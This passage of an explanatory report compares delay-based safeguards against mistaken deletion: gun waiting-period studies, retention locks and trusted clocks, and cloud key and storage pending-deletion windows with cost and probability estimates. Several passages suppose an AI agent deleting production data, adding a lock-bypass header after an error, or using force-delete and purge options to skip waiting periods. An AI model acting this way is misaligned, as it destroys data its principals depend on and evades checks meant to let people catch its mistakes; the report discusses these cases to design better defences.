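They estimated 17% fewer gun homicides, or about 36 fewer a year in an average state. Gun suicides fell by 7% to 11%, but the drop did not hold up in models that let each state follow its own long-term trend. Homicides without guns didn't change significantly, so would-be killers apparently did not switch to other weapons.

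Because states choose their own gun laws, one might adopt a waiting period just as violence is about to fall for other reasons. Luca and colleagues therefore looked separately at the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed a five-day wait on 19 states from February 1994 to November 1998. They again found 17% fewer gun homicides, and 6% fewer gun suicides. The act also introduced background checks, so the model has to separate their effect from that of the wait.

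The strongest challenge comes from *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (2024), in which Schell, Smart and colleagues at the RAND Corporation estimated the effects of ten kinds of gun law together, using deaths from 1979 to 2019. Their best estimate was that waiting periods made the gun homicide rate 0.99 times what it would otherwise have been, with a 95% range from 0.87 to 1.14. That range excludes a 17% reduction, which would be 0.83. They put the chance that waiting periods reduce gun homicides at 53%.

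Schell and colleagues' method leans towards small effects because it assumes at the start that any one law is as likely to raise deaths as to lower them, and probably changes them by no more than about 20%. They also warn against treating an uncertain estimate for one law as proof that the law doesn't work. Still, other studies give little support to a figure as high as 17%. In *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership and Homicides*, Koenig and Schindler (2018) studied a six-month rush to buy guns that began in late 2012. Compared with states without purchase delays, states with them had a smaller increase in handgun sales and 3% lower homicide rates.

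The evidence on suicide is more consistent. In *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun* (2018), Edwards, Nesson and colleagues found that purchase delays reduced gun suicides by 2% to 5%, with no significant rise in other suicides. Their working paper reported no significant change in homicides. Schell and colleagues' best estimate was a 2% fall in suicides, with a range from a 9% fall to a 6% rise.

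*The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026) uses county records for 1959 to 2019. It reports a larger fall in gun suicides, 12%, and finds that each extra day of waiting reduces them further. The second result would be useful for choosing the length of a window, but parts of the paper are hard to accept. It gives a fall of 0.92 deaths per 100,000 people overall and 14.4 per 100,000 among white people. Because white people are most of the population, the two figures can't both be right if they use the same scale. When states repealed their waiting periods, gun suicides rose by 4.5% but suicides without guns rose by 12.6%. It isn't obvious how a gun law could cause that, so something else was probably changing in those states.

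The safest reading seems to be that waiting periods reduce gun suicides by a few per cent. The effect is weaker where people can avoid the wait. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* (2026) describes research by Arnold and Priestley on county deaths from 1991 to 2019. They concluded that a national or regional rule would work better because fewer counties would border a state without one. Hadah and colleagues, who also discuss this research, suppose that buyers bypass the wait by driving across the state line.

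### What happens if the person does nothing

Both kinds of wait last only a few days and leave the decision with the person who made it. But a handgun buyer who does nothing doesn't get the gun, while a buyer who signs a contract and then does nothing is bound by it. To benefit from the wait, the contract buyer has to decide that they were wrong, remember that they can cancel, and do so in time.

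The handgun waiting period can also work when nobody notices an error and the buyer still wants the gun. Luca and colleagues suggest that it works partly by outlasting anger or suicidal impulses, which tend to be temporary. Someone who buys a gun in a crisis on Monday and collects it on Saturday may no longer be in crisis.

In 1968, the US Congress considered two ways to give borrowers three days to reconsider a loan secured by their home. The House of Representatives voted to make lenders disclose the terms three days before the borrower pledged the home. The final law instead let borrowers sign at once and cancel within three days. Borrowers with doubts could have backed out under the House's version by not signing, but under the final law they had to act to cancel.

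Deletion windows mostly follow the last law discussed. The handgun results therefore give little reason to expect these windows to catch errors, and the cancellation figures, though flawed, are the closer comparison.

### Whether an agent reconsiders

An AI agent's deletion request depends on its instructions, its notes and the results of earlier commands, so a delay alone doesn't remove the cause of the request, as it can when a person acts in anger. If the agent's notes wrongly describe the production database as an unused copy, they will still do so 48 hours later. A language model's output is partly random, so asking again may produce a different answer, but waiting a week before asking doesn't make that more likely than waiting a second.

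After requesting a deletion, the agent continues with its next task or the session ends. In most cases, it is not prompted to confirm the deletion later, and it does not reconsider the request during the pending-deletion window.

A wait could still help if the system used it to reopen the decision with new information. For example, the system could restart the agent after 40 of the 48 hours and give it a list of every program that has tried to connect to the database since Friday. If the customer website is on that list, the agent has evidence against the belief that nobody uses the database. Without the list, the agent would only be asked to confirm the same decision later, with no new information.

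A different agent, without the first one's notes, might do even better, for the same reason that an outsider could correct Woods's crews. But it also needs a separate source of information. If both agents rely on an inventory that labels the production database "test", the second will agree with the first.

The system could also drop the request by default, unless an agent or a person asks for the deletion again after the wait, with the new information. If the check never ran, the database would survive. But many correct deletions would also lapse, because the agent that requested them would have finished its work long before, and the company would keep paying to store databases it had meant to delete.

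## Retention locks and trusted clocks since the 1990s

Some storage systems use retention locks, which prevent anyone from deleting or changing stored data before a set date. Like a bank's time lock, a retention lock applies even to the owner's own staff. By design, it blocks every early deletion, including correct ones. The wait starts when someone stores the data, not when someone asks to delete it, and under the strictest locks nobody can shorten it.

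### From write-once discs to software

Retention locks come from record-keeping law. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets out in Rule 17a-4 how stockbrokers must keep records, because a broker under investigation may want to destroy old ones. According to the SEC, paragraph (f) of the rule allowed brokers to store records electronically only in a format that prevented anyone from rewriting or erasing them, known in the trade as WORM ("write once, read many").

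When the SEC adopted this version in 1997, WORM storage mostly meant discs. The text mentioned microfiche and CD-ROMs, according to National Law Review, and the SEC's *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements* describes how people used to burn CDs. A laser marks a recordable CD permanently, so the disc needs no software to protect it.

Storage makers later imitated the disc with software on ordinary hard drives. One such product is NetApp's SnapLock. In eWEEK's *SnapLock Locks Down Info*, reviewers with full administrative rights tried to rename, edit and delete protected files and failed. They could have destroyed the files only by smashing the drives. Unlike a CD, a drive can be reused once the lock on its files expires. However, the lock depends on the software having the correct date, while a CD's protection does not.

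On 12 October 2022, the SEC gave brokers an alternative to WORM, according to Sidley's *SEC Modernizes Broker-Dealer Recordkeeping Requirements* (2022). They may now use a system that lets people alter or erase a record, provided that it can re-create the original. Dechert's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Rule 17a-4 Electronic Recordkeeping Requirement* (2022) attributes the change to many brokers' use of systems that constantly update their records. The alternative is closer to a soft delete than to a lock, because the record appears to be deleted but the original stays recoverable.

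### How Amazon's lock works

Amazon S3, AWS's file storage service, keeps files in containers called buckets. According to AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*, each saved version of a file can have a retain-until date. A user can set the date directly or give the bucket a default period, which S3 adds to the version's creation time. With a default of 365 days, a file saved on 5 December 2026 stays locked until 5 December 2027. Users with the right permission can always move the date later, but the lock's mode determines whether anyone can move it earlier.

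In governance mode, most users can't delete the version or shorten the lock, but those with a special permission can. Their request must also include a header, a line of instructions, to bypass the lock. This should make an override deliberate, but AWS's website for managing S3 adds the header by default, so an administrator with the permission can delete a locked version there as if it had no lock.

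In compliance mode, nobody can delete the version or shorten its lock, not even the root user, who has full control of the account. The only way to delete the version before the lock expires is to delete the entire AWS account.

A legal hold also blocks deletion but has no end date, which suits a lawsuit or audit of unknown length. Anyone with the permission can place or lift one at any time, so it doesn't impose a wait. A file with both a hold and a retention period stays locked until both have ended.

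These protections cover only versions that already exist. A program can still save a new version of a locked file or send an ordinary delete command. S3 reports that the delete succeeded and adds a "delete marker", which makes the file look deleted but leaves the locked version in place. Only a request to erase the locked version itself produces an error. A mistaken deletion can still break a website that reads the file until someone removes the marker.

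S3's variable retention option also combines a lock with a window. Suppose a company sets a 30-day "event hold" on a file in compliance mode. While the hold is on, the retain-until date stays 30 days ahead of the present. To delete the file, someone must release the hold and then wait 30 days, during which a colleague can extend the date but nobody can make it earlier. AWS suggests this for recovering from ransomware or accidental deletion. The design is close to ideal for a watcher, although somebody still has to tell the colleague that the hold is off.

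Google Cloud's Bucket Lock lets administrators set a minimum age, up to 100 years, that files in a bucket must reach before they can be deleted, including those stored before the policy was set. Administrators can change the policy freely until they lock it, after which they can only lengthen the retention period. Microsoft Azure's retention policies also start unlocked for testing, and can run for up to 400 years.

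The promise that nobody can shorten a lock usually doesn't cover what happens to the customer's account itself. Google blocks the deletion of any project that contains a locked bucket, but the project's owner can remove the block. If an Azure customer stops paying, the ordinary contract terms govern what happens to the locked data. When a customer closes an AWS account, AWS suspends it for 90 days and then deletes even the backups in a locked vault. These are all ways around the lock, although closing an account is hard to do unnoticed, and AWS's 90-day suspension is itself a pending-deletion window.

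### Ten years instead of one

A mistake in setting a retention lock can be irreversible. If a company wants to keep 100 TB of files for a year in compliance mode, but someone types 3,650 days instead of 365, the files stay locked for about ten years.

Priyanka (2026), in *S3 cost calculator*, gives the price of standard S3 storage in Northern Virginia as $0.023 per GB a month for the first 50 TB. The next 450 TB cost $0.022 per GB, according to Toor, of the storage company Cloudian. AWS counts 1,024 GB to the terabyte, so the monthly bill is

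> 51,200 × $0.023 + 51,200 × $0.022 = $2,304

One year of storage costs $27,648 and ten years cost $276,480 at constant prices, so the extra zero adds $248,832. If the company had put the files in AWS's cheapest archive class, at $0.00099 per GB, the nine unwanted years would cost only about $10,950, but retrieving the files would take longer.

Walter and Tulledge (2023), in *Compliant WORM storage using NetApp SnapLock*, warn that a file on the strictest kind of SnapLock volume is locked for 30 years if nobody specifies an expiry date. The company can't reuse the disks until the last lock on them expires, so they advise customers to test on a volume with as few drives as possible. SnapLock can also automatically lock files that have not changed for a set time, which can be as short as five minutes, so it may lock a file that a program is still writing.

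Some services allow a grace period before a lock becomes permanent. AWS Backup, which stores backups in "vaults", requires one of at least 72 hours for a vault in compliance mode. The customer can remove the lock or change its settings until the period ends, but after that nobody can, including AWS. AWS warns customers to check for backups with their retention set to "Always", because the locked vault will keep them forever.

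In an older AWS service, by contrast, a lock lapses unless the customer confirms it. According to AWS's *Amazon Glacier Vault Lock*, starting a lock gives the customer a code and 24 hours to test the policy, which is already in full force. The customer must return the code within that time to complete the lock. The service is now closed to new customers.

The better default depends on which mistake is more likely. If nobody responds, AWS Backup makes a wrong lock permanent, while Glacier leaves data unprotected even if the customer meant to lock it. Glacier's rule seems safer for a lock that might last decades, because a customer who forgets to finish can start again, provided nobody has deleted the data in the meantime.

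A three-day grace period is unlikely to reveal the extra zero, however, because a ten-year lock behaves exactly like a one-year lock for the first year. Nothing fails, and the bill is the same. The first sign of the mistake comes when someone tries to delete the files after twelve months, long after the grace period has ended. AWS Backup lets customers choose a grace period of up to 36,500 days, but anyone who gains the right permissions can remove the lock during that time.

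A cap works better here because it doesn't rely on anyone noticing the mistake. AWS Backup customers can set a maximum retention period for a vault, and any new backup with a longer period fails. S3 customers can set a similar limit on a bucket. With a cap of 400 days, the request for 3,650 days fails immediately. A cap matters more if an agent has permission to set locks, since it could repeat the wrong number across thousands of files before anyone noticed.

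### Why the clock matters

Retention software compares the retain-until date with the current time. If an administrator of a company's own storage system could set its clock forward to 2040, every lock due to end before then would appear to have expired, and the administrator could delete the files. An intruder with the administrator's password could do the same, or tamper with the server that supplies the system's time. S3 customers have no access to Amazon's clocks, so Amazon has to secure them.

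NetApp's answer is a separate Compliance Clock. It takes its starting time from the system clock and from then on counts ticks of the hardware, regardless of what anyone does to the system clock. Each locked volume also keeps its own time, which the software updates as follows:

> new volume time = stored volume time + (Compliance Clock now − Compliance Clock at last update)

If someone moves the disks to another machine, the software can't measure the elapsed time by comparing the two machines' clocks. It counts that time as zero, so the volume's clock falls slightly behind.

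The Compliance Clock also stops during a power cut and resumes where it left off, as NetApp's *Why is there a time difference between system clock and SnapLock Compliance* confirms. QNAP, which makes smaller storage devices, counts only running time too. In QNAP's *How is a WORM retention period counted in QuTS Hero and QES?*, a file gets a 72-hour lock at 18:00 on Monday and the device is off from 01:00 to 06:00 on Tuesday, so the lock ends at 23:00 on Thursday, five hours late.

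Both companies prefer a late release to an early one. Makers of bank time locks did not, because they could also rely on the combination lock. Once a retention lock expires, only ordinary permissions protect the data, and the people the lock was meant to stop may well have those permissions.

Because nobody can change the Compliance Clock, it has to start with the right time. If the system clock is a year fast when the administrator starts it, every lock with a fixed end date will expire a year early. NetApp's older software did not allow the clock to be restarted. Since version 9.14.1, according to NetApp's *Initialize the Compliance Clock*, an administrator can restart it, but only when the system holds no locked volumes. On NetApp's virtual and cloud systems, the clock can also correct itself from a time server if it is off by more than a day. The lock is then only as secure as that server,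 which the administrator has to confirm is trustworthy.

Other vendors monitor the ordinary clock for sudden changes. On Dell's Data Domain backup systems, a second person, the security officer, must approve any command that could change the time. The system also compares its clock with times it has saved on disk and adds up the discrepancies. According to Dell's *Secure system clock*, if the total exceeds two weeks, the file system shuts down until the security officer restarts it. A patient attacker might still gain a few days without triggering the shutdown, which would matter for a 14-day lock but hardly for a seven-year one.

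Veeam's *How Immutability Works* describes a check that runs every ten minutes in the company's backup software. The software compares how far the clock has moved with how far it should have moved, and also with the computer's hardware clock. If the total shift exceeds 24 hours, the software stops removing and adding locks, so new backups have no protection until someone resets the check. The same happens if the machine is off for more than a day, for example during a long power cut.

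### When an agent makes the mistake

If an agent with full administrative rights deletes a production database and then tries to delete backups held in compliance mode, the second deletion fails, and the backups survive whether or not anyone notices in time. Governance mode is weaker because an agent running with an administrator's permissions could add the bypass header itself, especially if it treats the error message as an obstacle to get around.

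The lock protects only what the company has backed up. If the last backup ran at midnight and the agent deleted the database at 17:00, the day's orders are gone, and the site stays down until someone restores the backup.

The length of a lock still matters when the damage is less obvious. Suppose a company makes a backup every night and locks each one for 30 days. On 1 June an agent overwrites thousands of customer addresses with wrong ones. The last good backup dates from 31 May, and its lock ends on 30 June. Staff who notice on 20 June can restore the addresses. By 15 July, every backup still under lock contains the wrong ones. The lock's expiry doesn't delete the good copy, but companies often schedule a clean-up job to delete old backups as soon as their locks end. The inequality from the first section applies again, with a window of about 30 days instead of 48 hours.

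A longer lock costs more. Thirty full copies of a 1 TB database cost about $707 a month at S3's standard rate, and sixty cost twice that. Backup software can reduce the bill by saving only what has changed since the previous copy.

Longer locks also conflict with duties to erase personal data. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right in many circumstances to have their data erased "without undue delay". A shop can remove a customer from its live database the same day, but not from a locked backup. The last copy is gone in about a month if the lock lasts 30 days, but a seven-year lock means the shop will hold the data for years after it had to erase it. The law makes an exception for records that EU or national law requires a company to keep, but a shop that locked its backups only as a precaution can't rely on that exception.

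Walter and Tulledge misleadingly list the GDPR among the rules that require nonerasable storage. The GDPR requires companies to protect personal data against accidental loss, but it doesn't require nonerasable storage.

The shop could avoid the conflict by encrypting each customer's records with a separate key and destroying that key when the customer asks for erasure. The locked backup would remain, but nobody could read that customer's records in it. Google won't let the shop destroy a key in Google's own key service while that key encrypts files under a bucket lock, so the shop would have to encrypt the records itself before uploading them. Regulators would also have to accept destroying the key as erasure. The method creates a new way to bypass the lock, because an agent that can destroy the keys can make every locked backup unreadable without deleting any.

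## Pending deletion in cloud services since the mid-2010s

Cloud companies guard against the loss of encryption keys by making customers wait before a deletion becomes final. AWS Key Management Service (KMS), which stores customers' encryption keys, has had a waiting period since it first offered deletion, around November 2015. Until then, customers could only disable a key, which prevents its use until someone re-enables it.

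In the same announcement, AWS introduced a charge of $1 a month for each disabled key from April 2016, and pointed out that customers could avoid it by deleting the key. This gives a company with thousands of old keys a reason to delete them permanently rather than leave them disabled.

### Why deleting a key destroys the data

KMS mostly protects data indirectly. When a company creates an encrypted disk, the disk service requests a new "data key" from KMS and uses it to encrypt the contents. KMS also encrypts the data key under the company's KMS key, and the disk service stores that encrypted copy with the disk. To open the disk later, the service sends the copy to KMS, which decrypts it.

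One KMS key can protect many data keys. Once it is deleted, nothing can decrypt them, and the data they encrypted stays on the disks but is unreadable. Deleting a typical key, which is only 32 bytes long, can therefore make a very large archive useless.

Keeping a copy of the key elsewhere doesn't necessarily help. Customers can create a key on their own equipment and import it, but AWS ties data encrypted under an ordinary symmetric key, which encrypts and decrypts with the same secret, to one particular KMS key, so a new KMS key made from the same secret can't decrypt the old data. Customers can rebuild some other types, such as imported asymmetric keys, which have a public and a private half.

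### From request to deletion

A KMS key is normally enabled or disabled. Deleting it adds a third state, pending deletion:

1. An administrator selects the key and asks for its deletion. AWS's website shows when anyone last used the key, asks for a waiting period of 7 to 30 days and makes the administrator tick a box. A program can send the same request in one command, and if it gives no period, KMS waits 30 days.
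2. The key enters the pending state, and KMS almost immediately starts refusing every request to encrypt or decrypt with it.
3. The waiting period runs. It can last up to 24 hours longer than the administrator chose.
4. Until it ends, anyone with the right permission can cancel. According to AWS's *Cancel key deletion*, the key then becomes disabled, and somebody has to enable it before it works again.
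5. If nobody cancels, KMS deletes the key for good.

A tired engineer could overlook the fourth step. Cancelling the deletion saves the data, but the website stays down until someone also enables the key.

The wait cannot be set to less than seven days. An administrator who chose 30 days could cancel and request seven instead, but the seven days would start from the new request. A company can also write a policy that raises the minimum, for example by accepting only requests for the full 30 days.

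A key with copies in several regions can take much longer to delete. According to AWS's command reference for *schedule-key-deletion*, the original stops working when someone schedules its deletion, but its waiting period begins only after KMS has deleted the last copy. If someone forgets to delete a copy in Frankfurt, for example, the original can stay unusable but recoverable indefinitely.

### Who finds out and who can cancel

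KMS writes one log entry when someone schedules a key for deletion and another when it deletes the key, but these are little use as a warning unless someone reads the log. Customers have to set up their own alarm for attempts to use a key that is pending deletion, with a filter that searches the log for the resulting error message and triggers an email.

According to AWS's *Create an alarm that detects use of a KMS key pending deletion*, the email reports that the alarm has changed from "OK" to "Alarm" but doesn't identify the key or what the program was trying to do. The recipient has to look those up in the log. The email goes out only when the alarm changes state, so a failed attempt to use a second key while the alarm is already on won't trigger another email.

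The alarm also goes off only if someone tries to use the key. A company that wants to know about the deletion request needs a separate alert for the first log entry, which would reach the watcher within minutes instead of when the next job runs.

Scheduling a key's deletion and cancelling it require separate permissions, but AWS's *Control access to key deletion* (2026) notes that key administrators typically have both. Anyone with full administrative access also has both, including an agent running with an administrator's rights. There is a good case for giving more people permission to cancel, such as every engineer who might be on duty at a weekend, because the worst they could do with it is leave an unwanted key disabled.

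### Failure as a warning

The second step in the list is the most useful part of the design. It makes a resource unusable as soon as its deletion is scheduled, instead of at the end of the window.

Disabling a key during the 30-day wait before deletion can reveal whether anyone still uses it. Suppose an administrator schedules a key for deletion in the mistaken belief that nobody uses it. The payroll program fails the first time it needs the key, and the payroll staff complain while someone can still cancel the deletion. If the key kept working during the wait, everything would look normal until the data was lost.

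This partly solves the problem of Woods's control-room crews, who needed an outsider to point out their misjudgements. The people who notice a failed payroll run don't share the administrator's belief about the key, and may never have heard of the key. They also don't have to read a deletion notice, since they discover the problem through their own work.

Scheduling a deletion by mistake causes an outage during the waiting period. If an agent schedules the deletion of a key that an online shop uses constantly, the shop may be down within minutes. With a key this heavily used, though, the outage will also prompt somebody to cancel the deletion the same day.

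Disabling a key tests whether anything still depends on it, as a pending-deletion window does, but without a deadline. Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* recommends disabling a key first and watching the logs for failures. If a process uses the key once a quarter, Google advises leaving the key disabled until that process has completed successfully. AWS gives similar advice.

Google Cloud's *Control key version destruction* describes an optional policy that requires keys to be disabled before they are destroyed. If no user has permission to both disable and destroy keys, destroying an enabled key takes two people. This arrangement would suit an agent well, because the agent could disable keys that look unused, and a person could destroy them some months later if nothing had broken.

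### When nothing fails

The cut-off gives no warning if programs can keep running without contacting KMS. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* explains how this happens with an encrypted disk. When a server connects to the disk, KMS decrypts the disk's data key, and the server's hardware keeps it for as long as the disk stays attached. The server then reads and writes without contacting KMS again, so losing the KMS key has no immediate effect.

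A server like this can run for months or years. Say an agent schedules the key's deletion on 1 June with a 30-day wait. KMS deletes the key on 1 July, and the server works normally until someone detaches the disk for maintenance in August. The disk won't attach again, and nobody can recover its contents. In July the company could have copied the data off the running server, but it had no reason to.

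The deletion of an asymmetric key can be even harder to notice. Anyone may download the public key and use it to encrypt messages outside AWS. They get no error when the private key is pending deletion or gone, so they can keep sending messages that nobody will ever be able to read.

In April 2026, AWS added a check before the waiting period begins. KMS now records when each key was last used, and customers can write a policy that blocks the deletion of recently used keys (AWS, 2026). A sample policy on the AWS security blog prevents users from scheduling the deletion of a key used in the past 365 days. In Wan and Bolton's terms, this is a lockout, since it stops only deletions that look wrong.

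The check can miss keys that are still needed. Tracking began on 23 April 2026 in most regions, so a key that a company uses only for a report every March will show no recorded use until March 2027. A key also appears unused if the server that depends on it has run for a year without contacting KMS. AWS warns customers not to rely on the last-used date alone. An agent with a key administrator's usual permissions could also remove the rule by editing the policy.

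### The chance of a failure in time

How well the cut-off works depends on how often something needs the key. Suppose a job needs it every *P* days, the window is *W* days, and people take *r* days to respond to a failure and cancel. If someone requests the deletion at a random point in the job's cycle, the next run is equally likely to fall at any time in the following *P* days. To be of use, it has to fall in the first *W* − *r* of them. So

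> chance of a timely failure ≈ (*W* − *r*) / *P*

with a maximum of 1, and 0 if the response takes longer than the window.

For a monthly job and a two-day response, a 7-day window gives 5/30, or 17%, and a 30-day window gives 28/30, or 93%. The next table uses the same two-day response for other jobs and adds a 90-day window, the default in Microsoft's key service.

| How often a job needs the key | 7-day window | 30-day window | 90-day window |
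|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Every 30 days | 17% | 93% | 100% |
| Every 90 days | 6% | 31% | 98% |
| Every 365 days | 1% | 8% | 24% |

A one-week window protects constantly used keys as well as a three-month one. For a key used only by a quarterly job, AWS's longest window misses about two-thirds of mistaken deletions, and its shortest misses nearly all of them. A window must last at least *P* + *r* days to be sure of catching a failure, which is 32 days for the monthly job and 92 for the quarterly one. AWS's 30-day maximum is two days too short for the monthly job.

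A slow response matters more when the window is short. If responding takes four days instead of two, the chance that a monthly job reveals a mistaken deletion in time drops from 17% to 10% with a 7-day window, but only from 93% to 87% with a 30-day one. A two-day response would use up all of Railway's 48-hour window.

A failure is useful only if someone traces it to the pending deletion. Suppose they do so in 70% of cases, which is a guess. The chance of saving the key with a 30-day window is then

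> monthly job: 0.93 × 0.70 = 65%
>
> quarterly job: 0.31 × 0.70 = 22%

The true share could be higher, because KMS returns an error saying that the key is pending deletion. But a job may record only that it failed, and the person who sees that may know nothing about keys. An agent told to get the job running again might create a new key. The job would then succeed, and the only warning about the old data would stop.

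The formula also assumes that one job uses the key, runs on schedule and contacts KMS every time. A second job would improve the chances. An archive that the company opens only after a disaster has no *P* to put into the formula, and the chance of a failure in any particular month is close to zero.

The assumption of random timing is the least realistic. People tend to clean up when they finish a piece of work. If a finance team deletes old keys the day after closing the quarter's accounts, the next quarterly run is about 90 days away, and a 30-day window will end long before that run can reveal the mistake.

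Deleting keys by date of last use also changes the odds of catching a mistake. If a company deletes only keys that have been idle for at least 180 days, and its records are complete, it will no longer delete a monthly or quarterly job's key by mistake. The window would have been good at catching those mistakes. An annual job's key can still qualify for deletion. Its next run falls within the following 185 days, so a 30-day window catches 28/185 of these mistakes, or 15%, which is better than the 8% in the table but still poor.

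### How other services compare

Other cloud services have adopted the same basic design with different settings. The table also includes AWS Secrets Manager, which stores passwords and access codes, and Google Cloud Storage, which stores files. A Google "project" holds everything belonging to one application, such as its servers, databases and files.

| Service | Minimum and default wait | Does use stop at once? | Who is notified | Who can cancel | Who can shorten or skip the wait |
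|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS | 7 days; 30 by default | Yes, except where a data key is already in memory | Nobody, unless the customer builds an alarm | Usually the key's administrators | Nobody, below 7 days; customers can remove imported key material at once |
| Google Cloud project | 30 days, fixed | Yes | The requester and the company's technical contacts, by email | Project owners | No option for the whole project, but some files may go after 7 days |
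| Google Cloud KMS | 24 hours, or none for import-only keys; 30 days by default | Yes | Nobody, unless the customer sets up an alert | Key administrators | Nobody, once the key exists |
| Azure Key Vault with purge protection | 7 days; 90 by default | Yes | Nobody, unless the customer sets up an alert | Users with a special permission | Nobody, including Microsoft |
| AWS Secrets Manager | 7 days; 30 by default | Yes | Nobody, unless the customer builds an alarm | Users with permission to restore secrets | Users who can delete secrets, by adding an option to the command |
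| Google Cloud Storage soft delete | 7 days, which is also the default; 0 turns it off | Yes | Nobody, unless the customer sets up an alert | Users with permission to restore files | Nobody, for files already deleted; bucket administrators can turn it off for later ones |

All six stop use immediately, so they differ mostly in who is told about a deletion and who can avoid the wait. Only Google's project deletion sends an email automatically. Google Cloud's *Delete and restore projects* lists the recipients as the user who started the deletion and any technical contacts the company has registered. When an agent deletes a project through its own account, the email to the user may not reach a human. If the company has not registered any technical contacts, there may be no other email.

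The 30-day recovery period for a deleted project is also partly misleading, because Google warns that Cloud Storage may delete the project's files after seven days. An owner who restores the project on day 20 could get back the servers without the files. Soft delete on the files doesn't help, because it doesn't work once someone has deleted the whole project.

Google's documentation is also inconsistent about the window for keys. Google Cloud's *Key version states* gives a default of 30 days and a maximum of 120, fixed when someone creates the key. The help text for *gcloud kms keys versions destroy*, the command that destroys a key, still gives 24 hours. An engineer who believed the help text might give up on a key after two days, even though the 30-day default would leave four more weeks to restore it.

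Cancelling a deletion doesn't always restore everything. After restoring a Google project, the owner has to reconnect it to a billing account, and some services take up to 36 hours to resume. Microsoft warns that recovering a deleted key vault doesn't restore its access rules, which administrators have to recreate. This work and waiting could add a day or more to an outage, though that is minor compared with losing the data.

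### Ways to skip the wait

AWS made an exception in Secrets Manager to accommodate automation. The service originally reserved a deleted secret's name during the window, so a script that deleted a secret and tried to recreate it under the same name would fail. In August 2018, AWS added the `ForceDeleteWithoutRecovery` option, which deletes a secret permanently without a window, and presented it as a way to make such automated jobs easier (AWS, 2018).

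The software that most needs a deletion window therefore has an official option to skip it. An AWS help article still suggests this option to people who need to delete a secret immediately, after explaining that they can't reuse the secret's name on the website until the window ends. Elsewhere, AWS tells customers to use it "with caution". An agent that gets the error about the name and searches for a fix is likely to find the option. Someone reading the agent's commands would see the option's long name, but by then the secret would be gone.

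KMS customers can bypass the waiting period for imported keys by removing the imported secret from the KMS key on demand (AWS, 2016). They can reverse this by importing the same secret again, so the removal is disastrous only if they haven't kept a copy. Customers who keep keys in their own hardware can also delete them there, outside KMS's control.

Purge protection in Azure Key Vault prevents anyone from skipping the waiting period before a deleted key is destroyed, but it is off by default. Without it, a deleted key is still recoverable at first, and a second command, called a purge, destroys it immediately. Microsoft suggests giving purge permission to a separate, trusted role, but an agent with the account owner's rights can send both commands one after the other. Once purge protection is on, even Microsoft can't override the wait, and customers can't turn the protection off.

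Microsoft's *Azure file share soft delete* explains how to permanently delete a soft-deleted file share early: restore it, turn soft delete off, and delete it again. *Soft delete for Azure Backup* describes the same procedure for backups, which are otherwise kept for 14 days after deletion, and recommends an alert for when somebody turns soft delete off. The procedure takes three commands instead of one, so nobody is likely to do it by accident, but an agent trying to free up space could follow it as easily as a person.

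On Google Cloud Storage, a user can't shorten a deleted file's retention period by restoring the file and deleting it again. Restoring the file creates a new live copy, and Google Cloud keeps the deleted one until its original period ends. Turning off soft delete, the feature that retains deleted files, affects only later deletions.

Deleting a container can also bypass the waiting period on its contents. Microsoft's soft delete for individual files, which it calls blobs, can keep deleted files for up to 365 days, but it doesn't cover files lost when someone deletes the folder-like container or the whole storage account that held them. Microsoft offers a separate soft delete for containers and a lock for accounts, and customers have to turn on each of them.

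Some services, such as Google's Secret Manager, destroy secrets immediately by default. Google Cloud later added an optional delay and an optional notification each time anyone tries to destroy a secret. The notification goes out at the start of the delay, when it is most useful, but only customers who have already thought about accidental deletion are likely to turn on either feature.

### What the wait costs

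Keeping deleted files takes up space, and customers pay for it. Noer and Roth (2024), in *Managing Cloud Storage soft delete at scale*, give a formula for Google's service:

> cost = length of the window × amount deleted × price of storage

If a company deletes 100,000 GB in a month at $0.02 per GB a month, a 7-day window costs

> (7 / 30.4375) × 100,000 × $0.02 = $459.96

where 30.4375 is the average number of days in a month. For a company that stores 1,000,000 GB, this adds 2.3% to the storage bill. The cost grows in proportion to the window, so 90 days would cost about $5,914 and add nearly 30%.

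The percentage is far higher for temporary files. If a program deletes a file after an hour, the customer pays for one hour of storage without a window and 169 hours with a 7-day window. Noer and Roth recommend turning soft delete off where the files are easy to regenerate, and Google provides a tool that lists the most expensive buckets and turns it off for those the customer selects. Google Cloud's *Disable soft delete* includes a short script that turns it off for every bucket in an organisation.

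Instaclustr, which runs databases for its customers, turned off soft delete on its Google buckets because of the extra charge. This was reasonable because the company already kept backups for seven days after a deletion. A company that turns off soft delete to save money and has no other copy of its data cannot recover anything it deletes afterward.

Billing can also encourage customers to avoid the wait. Google continues to charge for Oracle databases in a project that is pending deletion. Google Cloud's *Shut down and restore a project with Oracle resources* explains that customers can stop the charges by deleting the databases first, but can't recover them afterward. AWS doesn't charge for secrets that are pending deletion, so customers don't save money by avoiding the wait.

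Noer and Roth also say that soft delete lets an organisation clear out old data more quickly, because it can undo its mistakes. The risk, as with cooling-off periods, is that people check less before they act.

Reserving a deleted resource's name and releasing it for reuse can both cause problems. Azure reserves a deleted vault's name until the waiting period ends, and Secrets Manager does the same for secrets. This prevents a name clash on recovery but can interfere with scripts that reuse the name. A deleted Google project's ID can never be reused. Google Cloud Storage lets someone create a new bucket under a deleted bucket's name, but nobody can then restore the old bucket until the new one is removed. An agent that deleted a bucket, saw the website break and created an empty bucket with the same name to fix it would block recovery of the original.

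A wait also delays crypto-shredding, which is erasing data by destroying its encryption key. Google advises that a shorter minimum wait allows companies to do this promptly. After the wait, the key can remain in Google's systems for up to 45 more days, so complete deletion may take 75 days with the default settings and 165 with the longest window.

The cut-off helps here too, because nobody can use the key during the wait. But anyone with permission to cancel the deletion could still restore the key and read the data. A shop that has promised to erase a customer's records can make them unreadable the same day, but it can't honestly say they are gone until the wait ends.

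## Timelocked cryptocurrency vaults since the mid-2010s

A bank can sometimes reverse a fraudulent transfer, but nobody can reverse one on Bitcoin, whose blockchain is a shared log of payments that thousands of computers keep and only add to. A wallet's owner signs payments with a private key, which is a secret number. *Bitcoin Covenants* (Möser, Eyal and Sirer, 2016) points out that anyone who learns the key can move the coins instantly, anonymously and irreversibly.

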